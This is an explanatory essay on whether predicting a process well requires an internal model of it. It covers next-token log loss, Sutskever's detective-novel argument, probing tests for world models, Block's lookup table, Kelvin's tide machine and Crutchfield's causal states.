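# Prediction and internal models: does forecasting a system well require modelling what generates it?

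## The argument and the terms it uses

A *predictor* is any system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what came before. Examples include a weather service and an astronomer working out where Mars will be next spring. A *language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a predictor. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and usually train it further afterwards. The *generating process* is whatever in the world produces the things a predictor forecasts. It includes causes nobody observes, such as the condition of a patient's liver, which affects their blood results. The *hidden state* is the condition of the process at a given moment, which the data only partly reveal.

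Good forecasters often seem to work from a model of the generating process. Weather services simulate the atmosphere, and astronomers compute orbits from gravity. Some AI researchers generalise from cases like these and argue that a system has to model whatever produces a thing in order to predict it very well. If they are right, a machine trained only to continue documents could not do so very well without learning a model of the world those documents describe and of the people who wrote them.

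### The argument in its holders' words

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might let a machine match people but never surpass them. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word.) Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." He granted that this is statistics, but said that to compress those statistics, a system needs to find out what in the world gives rise to them. When people write the text, that includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever held that a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

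He gave a fuller version the same month in a conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that compresses it very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". The more accurately the network predicts text, he argued, the more faithful that representation is. To make this plausible, he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who committed the crime, and the task is to predict the next word, the criminal's name.

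The example works because ordinary word statistics are not enough to predict the culprit's name. Any character's name would fit the grammar, and the evidence that separates them is scattered across the whole book. Sutskever had used the example more carefully on the podcast episode Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He said there that a very good system might narrow the culprit down to two or three names, and that "understanding" is a nebulous idea, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts. He put this more briefly in a talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023): "we want understanding, but we can optimize prediction".

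In the novel, however, the murder is invented and the author chose the culprit. A reader who knows the genre's conventions can sometimes name the murderer without following the clues. That reader is also using traces of the generating process, which in this case is a novelist writing a book.

Others have made the argument since. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), lecture notes for that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Geordie Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. A mathematician can see that the missing symbol stands for a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If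 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI threatens human survival. In its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, they write that predicting text accurately requires the ability to predict the "complicated and messy world behind the text".

None of these people sets the argument out step by step, but it comes apart into five premises:

1. Data carry traces of the process that made them.
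2. The best prediction uses every trace that bears on what comes next.
3. To use those traces is to track the state of the process.
4. Training for prediction finds a solution of this kind.
5. For human writing, the process includes the world described and the mind of the writer.

### Next-token training and log loss

To train a language model, developers first cut text into tokens from a fixed list. The list for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a recent model, has 200,019 entries. The network takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every entry on the list. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the *log loss*:

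loss = −log₂ p(the token that occurred)

Training slightly adjusts each of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves to the next example. Microsoft AI trained its model on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of this process.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through one such step in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*. A medical report says that a patient became confused and developed tremors on the third day after admission, and the next word will give the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The model assigns 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words. The doctor had written "normal", so the loss is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits. Training then shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction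 that makes "normal" more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model's task is harder than the doctor's, because the model has to predict a result that the doctor copied down.

A single miss does not show that 70% was a bad estimate. Suppose that out of 100 reports containing that sentence, 70 continue with "elevated", 20 with "normal" and 10 with something else (counted here as one outcome). The best probabilities for a predictor that sees only that sentence are 70%, 20% and 10%, which give an average loss of 1.16 bits. At these probabilities, the adjustments from the individual reports cancel out.

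Suppose that 60 of the 100 reports mention liver disease some pages earlier, and that 57 of those 60 continue with "elevated", 2 with "normal" and 1 with another word. The other 40 then split 13, 18 and 9. A predictor that uses the earlier mention can reduce its average loss to 0.81 bits. These figures are invented, but they illustrate premises 1 and 2. The diseased liver has left a trace in the text, and a predictor that ignores the trace has a higher average loss. The same calculation applies to the detective novel. With eight equally likely suspects the loss is 3 bits, and a predictor that has correctly narrowed them down to two has a loss of only 1 bit.

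Log loss also connects prediction with compression, which is why Sutskever moves freely between the two. A coding scheme can use roughly −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so better predictions produce a shorter file. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining (the next-token stage) as training a compressor "or, equivalently, predictor" on a very large body of data, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026).

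### Where the premises are open to doubt

Premise 1 is a weak assumption, but it can be false. If nothing else in the report depends on the patient's ammonia level, no predictor, however capable, can infer that level from the rest of the report.

The argument depends more on premise 3. The predictor that noticed the liver disease gives probabilities that change with the patient's liver condition, and in that sense it tracks the hidden state. One could also say that it has registered that two phrases tend to occur together. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defends a position close to the second reading, that predicting a signal, even one as complex as language, does not need grounding (a link between symbols and what they stand for). Its evidence is that language models pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with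 both. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that text is enough to train on but not what the network has built internally in order to succeed.

Counting phrases is not enough to predict text well. Williamson observes that most sequences of words, even short and sensible ones, never occur anywhere; when he wrote, Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna". A good predictor therefore has to generalise well beyond the phrases in its training data. This leaves open what more it must do before it has a model of anything.

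Premise 4 is about learning. By the chain rule of probability, a next-token predictor can express any distribution over texts, but the existence of a good predictor does not mean that training will find it. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a straightforward task on which standard training fails to produce one. They attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens at every step of training, rather than to the network's design or to generating one token at a time. One counterexample does not show that training fails on ordinary text, where it plainly works very well, but it does mean that premise 4 has to be checked case by case.

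Even when training produces a good predictor, several different predictors may fit the data, and which one emerges depends on the system's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to learn. It may learn a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts well on the training data but fails when conditions change. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, warns against inferring a system's inner workings from its training task. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, he argues, the inside of a language model need not look like guessing at tokens, and is probably a model of the world. But if the training task does not determine a system's inner workings, it cannot guarantee a world model either.

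For premise 5, the medical report shows how the two parts of the process are mixed together. The next word is whatever the doctor wrote, and the doctor may have misread the laboratory slip. A predictor therefore does best when it takes into account both the doctor's habits and the state of the patient's blood.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who discuss the argument tend to slide between three conclusions of very different strength.

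The weakest claim is that *modelling can improve prediction*. Whenever the hidden state affects what comes next and the data so far contain some information about it, a system that tracks the state can reach a lower loss than one that does not. The drop from 1.16 to 0.81 bits is a small example. This claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether any particular system achieves a lower loss by tracking the state.

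A stronger conclusion is that *a perfect predictor must encode the state*. If two histories call for different forecasts, a system that always gives exactly the right probabilities must be in a different internal condition after each. Its internal condition must therefore reflect, in some way, whatever the past reveals about the hidden state that the future depends on. This conclusion needs no premise about training, but it applies only to an ideal predictor, and nobody has one for text. Pachocki reports that the average log loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8. He also says that OpenAI does not know the lowest loss possible, which even the best predictor would have because the data are partly random. It is therefore unknown how close these models are to the ideal.

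The strongest conclusion, which Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Soares assert, is that *actual good predictors contain a model of the causes*. It needs premise 4 and a richer notion of a model. A *world model* is an internal structure that tracks the hidden state of a process and how it changes, and that the system uses to predict. A system could have a world model without having a *causal model*, which also represents what would happen if somebody changed part of the process from outside, for instance by giving the patient a drug that lowers ammonia.

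Sutskever's remark about fidelity is an attempt to get from the perfect predictor to real ones: the nearer the prediction comes to perfect, the more of the world the network must have captured. Average loss is a coarse guide to that, however. The culprit's name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000. Narrowing eight suspects to two saves 2 bits, which is 0.00002 bits per token over the whole book. A network could come extremely close to the best possible average and still be hopeless at solving murders. (It also follows that a tiny improvement in the average may conceal a large gain in ability, and Pachocki expects just that as losses approach the floor.)

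Sutskever has since become more guarded about what training achieves. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still calls the training data "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he says the models generalise dramatically worse than people. One would expect this if the models' picture of the world were patchy, though poor generalisation could have other causes.

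### Today's language models are no longer pure predictors

Present-day chatbots are an awkward test of this argument because prediction is only the first stage of their training. In the second stage, called *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Microsoft AI writes that the first stages of training gave its model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" without settling how it should behave; thousands of steps of reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that early models such as GPT-2 learned only to predict, whereas the outputs of current models also have "a quality of steering". For example, ChatGPT may give a dirty joke a clean ending even when a swear word is the most likely continuation.

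Sutskever told Patel that, according to what he had read on Twitter, companies were using more computing power for the second stage than for pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

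How much this matters for the argument depends on what the later training does. Pachocki thinks it mostly draws out abilities the network already gained in pretraining. Sutskever told Huang much the same in 2023, saying that in the second stage developers communicate what they want from the network and teach it no new knowledge. If so, a finished chatbot's abilities are still some evidence of what prediction produced. But if reinforcement learning also builds new abilities, a chatbot that solves a hard physics problem is poor evidence about prediction, and a network that has been through only the first stage is a better test.

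## What counts as a model of a process

Whether good prediction requires a model depends on what counts as a model. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early answer in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), starting from how prediction works. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. He translates the bridge into words and numbers, reasons from these to further words and numbers, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik pointed out that some machines go through the same three steps. An anti-aircraft predictor, which calculated where gunners should aim, turned an aircraft's movements into gear positions. The gears then moved to new positions, which gave the forecast.

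Craik used the word *model* for any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". He meant that the model works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the process. The small hull that shipbuilders towed through a tank when designing the Queen Mary looked like a ship, but a machine of pulleys and levers that predicts tides looks nothing like the sea. Craik added that every working model breaks down somewhere because it differs from what it models. On his account, then, calling something a model requires specifying what it models and in which respects.

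### A definition for neural networks

Craik's definition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can look at billions of numbers and see whether they work like the process being modelled. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that researchers can test. Its main example is a network that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One *neuron* (a single unit whose activity is a number) in the network turned out to track whether a review was favourable.

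In this example the world is the reviewers and their moods. Call one state of it w. The reviewer's writing turns w into text, α(w), and the first part of the network turns the text into internal activity, f₁(α(w)). A simple function g reads a simplified state off that activity, here by looking at the one neuron. Another simple function φ gives the simplified state directly from the world, here by asking a person to label the reviewer's mood. The network contains a world model if the two routes agree, at least approximately:

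g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The word "simple" is essential. If g could be any function, almost any network would qualify, because g could do the modelling itself.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function could read the state directly from the input. They call it *emergent* if no such function could read the state from the output, since a network trained to label moods has to represent moods. It is *causal* if it affects what the network produces, and *local* if it works only for some kinds of input.

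This is less than Craik required. In his models, the parts interact and one state leads to the next. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A network that represented the present accurately but had no rule for how things change could satisfy their basic definition, though it would not be a world model in the fuller sense given earlier.

### Four tests

Researchers can look for a model in four ways, each asking more of the system than the one before.

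The least demanding is to *read the state off the system*. For a neural network, researchers do this with a *probe*, a simple function trained to recover some quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe doesn't by itself show that the network worked the quantity out, because the input may already contain it in an easily recoverable form. Suppose a network receives the position of a ball in successive video frames. A probe will find the ball's speed in the network, but it would also find it in the raw input, because speed is just the difference between two positions. A theorem by Floris Takens extends this to much harder cases. If n numbers describe the state of a smooth, deterministic system, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth distortion. The same problem arises with language. Li and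 colleagues note that counts of which words occur near each other already roughly capture facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

The opposite worry is that a powerful probe may compute the state itself instead of reading it from the network. A fairly powerful probe recovered the positions of pieces from a network trained on records of Othello games, but Melanie Mitchell cautioned in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this was far from clear-cut evidence of a world model. As one safeguard, Li and colleagues suggest passing the same data through a random function in place of the trained network. If a probe does as well on the output, its success can't be attributed to the training. Even if the network did compute the state, its predictions may not depend on it.

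To test whether a network uses the information found in its internal state, researchers can alter that state and see whether the predictions change to match. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one, so the rest of the network was using the neuron. But the experiment doesn't show what the neuron represents. It could be the writer's mood, as Li and colleagues suggest, or merely the tone of the words so far. The two go together in most reviews, so sarcastic reviews would be a better test. The experiment also shows an effect on only one aspect of the text, since the neuron does not generally determine which character comes next. Finding no effect would be inconclusive too, because modern networks may store the same information at several layers, and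 the predictions may still depend on the unaltered copies.

A third test is whether the system can *reuse the state on new tasks*. Someone who has worked out that a patient's liver is failing can use this to predict the ammonia level, other blood test results and the length of the hospital stay, but a system that has only learned that "liver disease" often precedes "elevated" cannot. The *inductive bias probe* applies this idea by training a network a little further on a new task and checking whether what it learns there follows the supposed state. Choosing the tasks is difficult. If they are too similar to the original one, the same shortcut may work for all of them, and if they are too different, a failure may show only that the model is local. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

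The most demanding test is whether a system can predict what would happen if somebody changed the process from outside, such as whether the patient's confusion would clear if a doctor gave a drug that lowers ammonia. A system could use the state of the liver in a dozen forecasts and still get this wrong, because those forecasts all concern patients in whom nobody has intervened. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a ranking of solar system models, by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that makes the same point. A map is enough to show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also gives their relative positions on a later date. But finding out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier requires a simulation that includes gravity.

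This last test is especially weak for language models, because their training text may contain the answer. Many medical articles report what happens when doctors lower a patient's ammonia, and a system could repeat their findings. A fair test needs changes that nobody has written about. Even many correct answers would not show how the system arrived at them.

Researchers disagree about how much a system's internal workings matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, proposes measures of whether a system has recovered the structure of its world. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of judging by behaviour, whereas they focus on what happens inside the system. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a list. It seems unhelpful to say that such a program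 has a model of the game.

### The lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme version of this idea. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly, then storing the list in a machine. When a person types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block judged that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as well as the people who wrote the list.

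Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is only a capacity to respond sensibly, but his machine is easy to turn into a predictor. The predictor would be a table in which each row holds one possible text so far and the correct probabilities for the next token. Its log loss would be the lowest possible. In a very thin sense it would even encode the hidden state, as every perfect predictor must, through the row it selects. But it would contain nothing one would want to call a model. If two reports described the same liver disease in different words, their rows would be unconnected, so correcting one would leave the other unchanged. A probe could recover the patient's condition only by working it out from the text of the row. For a new task, somebody would have to fill in an entire new column.

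One can object that somebody had to fill in the rows. Block answered that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that no programmers need be involved. If scientists one day had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it step by step into a giant table, as software engineers speed up a program by computing results in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it any mental states we would grant the original. That is a fair point about tables made this way, but Block also noted that a table could come into existence by cosmic accident, with no mind or model behind it. Such an accident is wildly improbable but not contradictory, so accurate prediction does not *logically* require a model.

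### The reply from size

The best reply is that nobody could ever build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out nonsense would shrink the table, but not enough for longer texts. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table of those might fit in a large data centre, but by the same arithmetic, a passage of six sentences needs 10⁹⁰ rows and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

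The shortage of data is just as severe. The main phase of Microsoft AI's training run used 30 trillion tokens. These could fill in at most 3 × 10¹³ rows, and only if each token filled a different row and one example were enough to give the right probabilities.

Block accepted that the numbers are enormous but replied that he needed only logical possibility, because he was refuting a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Sutskever's claim about prediction, by contrast, was about networks that people actually train, with limited memory and data. "Requires a model" therefore has to mean "requires a model, given those limits", and in that sense the lookup table is not a counterexample. However, a table of all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses would fit easily on a phone, so predicting that game requires no model in either sense.

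Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), reports a stronger version of the reply. If a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation, we could explain how it did this in so little space only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts and could reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude anything from it about which programs are conscious.

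A small predictor must exploit some regularity in the data, because otherwise it would need a lookup table. But that regularity need not be the one a scientist would use to explain the process, and in the case of the tides it is not.

### Kelvin's tide-predicting machine

In the early 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that drew the coming tides for a port. As Woodworth (2020) explains in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, it relied on the fact that the height of the tide at a given place is very nearly a sum of regular oscillations:

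h(t) = Σ hᵢ cos(ωᵢt − gᵢ)

Each term has its own speed ωᵢ, size hᵢ and delay gᵢ. The speeds come from astronomy. The largest term in many places follows the Moon and repeats every 12 hours 25 minutes, and another follows the Sun and repeats every 12 hours. The sizes and delays differ from port to port. People found them by analysing past readings from a tide gauge, and a year of readings or less was enough.

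Each term had a wheel in the machine that turned at the right relative speed and moved a pulley up and down. A band running over all the pulleys added up their movements and drove a pen. Kelvin's first full-sized machine had ten terms and could draw a year of tides in about four hours (Woodworth 2016, *An inventory of tide prediction machines*). Two terms are enough to show why it worked. Suppose that at some port the Moon's term has a size of 2 metres and the Sun's 0.7 metres. High water is 2.7 metres above the average level when the two are in step, and 1.3 metres above when they are opposed. They drift in and out of step every 14.8 days, producing the spring and neap tides. Although the machine contained no water, it reproduced this pattern by adding the terms together.

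Craik counted the tide-predicting machine as a model, and the first two tests support him for the Moon and Sun. An observer can read the timing of the Moon's pull from the Moon's wheel. Turning that wheel forward a quarter of a revolution makes the lunar part of high water come about three hours earlier, as it would if the Moon were running that far ahead of schedule. The machine is only partly reusable, because its speeds are right for every port but each new port needs new sizes and delays, which the machine provides no way to work out.

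The depth of the sea and the shape of the coast affect the machine's forecasts only through two fixed numbers for each wheel. If engineers dredge the harbour or build a breakwater, the real tide changes and the machine goes on drawing the old one. In the open ocean the two numbers are enough, because they capture the water's steady response to each rhythm. Estuaries are harder to predict because shallow water distorts the tide as it moves. Woodworth writes that Arthur Doodson, who oversaw the construction of many of the later machines, doubted that they could handle estuaries even with many terms.

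Tide tables made in this way were good enough for ports to rely on into the 1960s. A compact, accurate predictor can therefore model one part of the generating process and reduce another to a few measured constants. A language model might likewise track some of the causes behind a text closely and have only convenient summaries of the rest.

### Modelling, simulating and understanding

Modelling, simulating and predicting a process are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. To *simulate* a process is to run a model of it forward, so that each state produces the next. A map of the solar system is a model, but it can't be run forward. Prediction doesn't always require simulation either. Anyone with the formula for the tide can calculate its height 100 days from now without working out the days in between. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)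 makes a similar distinction between a *predictor*, which learns to predict a single step, and a *simulator*, which chains steps together over a long stretch, responds to different actions and follows the laws of its domain. A language model writing a story feeds each token back in to produce the next, but this doesn't show whether anything inside the network is simulating the events of the story.

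*Understanding* is the hardest of the three to define. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, in a passage that fs.blog quotes, assumes that its core is having a "working model" of a thing in the mind, and compares this to a clock, which is a model of the Earth's rotation. But a model alone is not enough, since nobody thinks a clock understands astronomy. A person can use a model to explain, to plan and to notice when something has gone wrong. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that models of the physical world should put understanding first. It uses the word to mean identifying hidden states and causes, and treats prediction as a way to check and refine them. It warns that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable guide to action.

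Block went further and argued that even a perfect simulation might understand nothing. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and uses the result to control a robot. The robot would say whatever the philosopher would have said, but in Block's view it would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy. The reply from size does not apply here, because the computer solves the same equations at every step and needs no giant table. Block admitted that his argument was incomplete, and it rests heavily on intuition. William Lycan, objecting to a related example of Block's, argued that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might conclude just as confidently that nobody was thinking.

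The argument about prediction does not depend on settling this. Li and colleagues recommend asking whether a network has a world model, which experiments can address, and leaving aside whether it "understands". The difference matters for Williamson's hidden symbol. To predict the symbol reliably, a system probably has to keep track of which point the proof is about. Williamson also credits such a system with understanding, a further claim that Block would not have granted.

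## What the best possible predictor must keep track of

Williamson's hidden symbol suggests that a reliable predictor must keep track of certain information. For a perfect predictor, mathematicians can define that information exactly and prove that it is necessary.

### Randomness and error in the log loss

A predictor's average log loss has two parts. Let p(x) be the true probability, given the past, that x comes next, and let q(x) be the probability that the predictor assigns. The average loss is then

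−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the next token, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. No predictor working from the same past can reduce it. The second term is the *divergence* of the predictor's probabilities from the true ones, which is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, averaged over all the pasts that occur, and any loss above that comes from errors in the predictor's probabilities.

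In the invented medical reports, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and the predictor that ignored liver disease had a loss 0.35 bits higher. That excess is its divergence, the average of 0.29 bits on each of the 60 reports that mention liver disease and 0.43 bits on each of the other 40. This is the mathematical form of premise 2, that the best prediction uses every relevant trace.

The entropy is irreducible only for a predictor that sees nothing but the past text. Someone holding the laboratory slip could do better.

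### Causal states

A perfect predictor doesn't have to remember everything. If two pasts imply the same probabilities for everything that follows, it can treat them alike. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a theory on this idea in 1989. They defined a *causal state* as a class of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the future:

past₁ and past₂ share a causal state if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every possible future

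A fair coin has one causal state, because earlier tosses don't change the odds of the next one. A signal that repeats every seven steps has seven causal states.

The definition concerns the whole future, not just the next symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*: a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees 01 can be sure that the random digit is next. Someone who sees 10 can't tell whether the random digit was the 1 or the 0. Both should give even odds on the next digit, but for the digit after that, the first should be certain of a 0 and the second should assign a probability of 3/4 to a 1. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states.

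### Why a perfect predictor must distinguish them

Crutchfield and Young's theory implied that causal states are the least a perfect predictor can keep track of. Shalizi and Crutchfield published the first explicit proof a decade later, in *Computational Mechanics* (1999).

Suppose a predictor bases its forecasts only on a summary of the past, and that summary lumps together pasts from two different causal states. The best forecast for the lump is then a weighted average of two different sets of probabilities. This average always has more entropy than the two sets have on average separately. For example, the medical reports that mention liver disease have an entropy of 0.33 bits and the others have 1.53 bits, for a weighted average of 0.81 bits. Lumping them together raises the entropy to 1.16 bits.

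A predictor that lumps causal states together therefore has a loss above the minimum for some stretch of the future. So a summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction must keep them separate, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability. The summary may draw finer distinctions than necessary, but anyone who knows it can work out the causal state.

Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything useful for predicting the future a *sufficient statistic*, and the causal state is the smallest one. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that it is unique, meaning that any other sufficient statistic that needs as little memory is the same set of classes under different labels. An overview of the field, *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, describes every other optimal predictor as "really a disguised version of the causal states".

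This is a precise version of premise 3, but it is weaker than it may sound. The theorem specifies which distinctions a perfect predictor must make, not how it stores or organises them. Block's lookup table satisfies it, since each row belongs to exactly one causal state. Calling these states "causal" also does not mean that they are causes. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their work only in "an extremely weak sense", meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state need not show what would happen if somebody changed the process from outside.

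The requirement to predict the whole future also matters because language models are trained to predict one token at a time. When predicting only the next digit, a predictor could treat 01 and 10 alike without making its prediction worse. Whether this causes errors later depends on the predictor's design. A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and carries forward only a summary of fixed size, so if it treated the two pasts alike, it would go wrong one step later. A *transformer*, the design behind most language models, can look back at the earlier tokens at every step, so it could treat the two pasts alike now and still distinguish them later.

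### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

One might expect the causal states to match the hidden states of the process, but they often don't. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse a source with only two hidden states, A and B. With its 0s and 1s swapped, it works like this:

- From A, the source emits 1. It then stays in A or moves to B, each with probability 1/2.
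- From B, the source either emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, each with probability 1/2.

An observer who sees a 0 knows that the source has just returned to A. Each 1 after that makes B more likely. Suppose the observer has seen n ones since the last 0. The source may have stayed in A throughout, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. Or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps, and each of those n possibilities also has probability (1/2)ⁿ. B is therefore n times as likely as A:

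belief in B = n/(n + 1)

chance that the next symbol is 0 = n/(2(n + 1))

| Ones since the last 0 | Belief in B | Chance of a 0 next | How often this occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 19% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 | 0.5% |

Each value of n gives a different chance of a 0, so each is a separate causal state. Because n has no upper limit, a perfect predictor of the source needs infinitely many states, even though the source itself has only two.

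The difference arises because the observer can't see whether the source is in A or B and has to infer it. An ideal observer tracks a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. Someone who could see the hidden state would have an average loss of 0.5 bits per symbol, because the next symbol is certain in A and a coin toss in B. Someone who sees only the symbols can't do better than about 0.678 bits.

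A perfect predictor of this source can be built from a counter and one formula, but it needs more memory than the source does. Recording the source's own state takes 1 bit, while recording the causal state takes about 2.7 bits on average, by Marzen and Crutchfield's formula. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that sources in which the same symbol can lead to different hidden states typically have infinitely many causal states.

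### Good predictors and indistinguishable sources

The theorem applies only to perfect predictors, and a predictor of the two-state source can come close to perfect with very little memory. With no memory, its loss is 0.811 bits per symbol. Remembering the last symbol reduces this to 0.689, and remembering the last two reduces it to 0.680, within about 0.002 bits of the best possible. The predictor that remembers two symbols needs only three internal states, which record whether there have been zero, one, or at least two ones since the last 0, so it gives a 0 the same chance after two ones as after twenty. Marzen and Crutchfield likewise point out that a finite memory loses little here. Any finite predictive model of this source is an approximation, including the machines with one to five states used in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013).

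A predictor with a tiny average divergence can treat two causal states as the same only if they have nearly the same short-term future or one of them is rare. This gives some support to Sutskever's claim that more accurate prediction means a more faithful representation. But the guarantee holds only on average, so the predictor can still miss a rare distinction, such as the one that determines the culprit's name in a detective novel.

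Even with unlimited data, a perfect predictor can't tell apart two sources whose outputs have the same statistics. For example, a machine that counts the number of ones since the last 0, n, and emits a 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)) would produce a stream statistically identical to that of the two-state source. Marzen and Crutchfield regard the two-state source as minimal for generating the stream and the counting machine as minimal for predicting it.

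*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any process with two streams of output can be presented as two agents responding to each other. So finding a structure that resembles two interacting agents inside a predictor does not by itself show that two agents produced the data.

### Easy to generate, infeasible to predict

The theorem also doesn't account for how much computation prediction takes. Suppose a document contains lines such as "8051 = 83 × 97". To write one, a program picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and prints the product first. A predictor reading from left to right has to find the factors of 8051, which takes a little work. If the primes have 300 digits each, the program still needs only a fraction of a second to write the line, but the predictor has to factor their product. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends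 on nobody being able to do that in a reasonable time.

If the smaller factor always comes first, the product determines both factors, so their entropy given the product is zero and a perfect predictor would have no loss on them. A predictor that cannot factor the product has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the line.

The difficulty of prediction depends on the order in which things appear. If the program printed the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them to get the product. Order also matters for *hashes*, short codes that a computer can easily calculate from text but that are designed to be infeasible to reverse. If a document gives a long random password and then its hash, the hash is easy to predict, but if the hash comes first, the predictor can do little better than guess the password.

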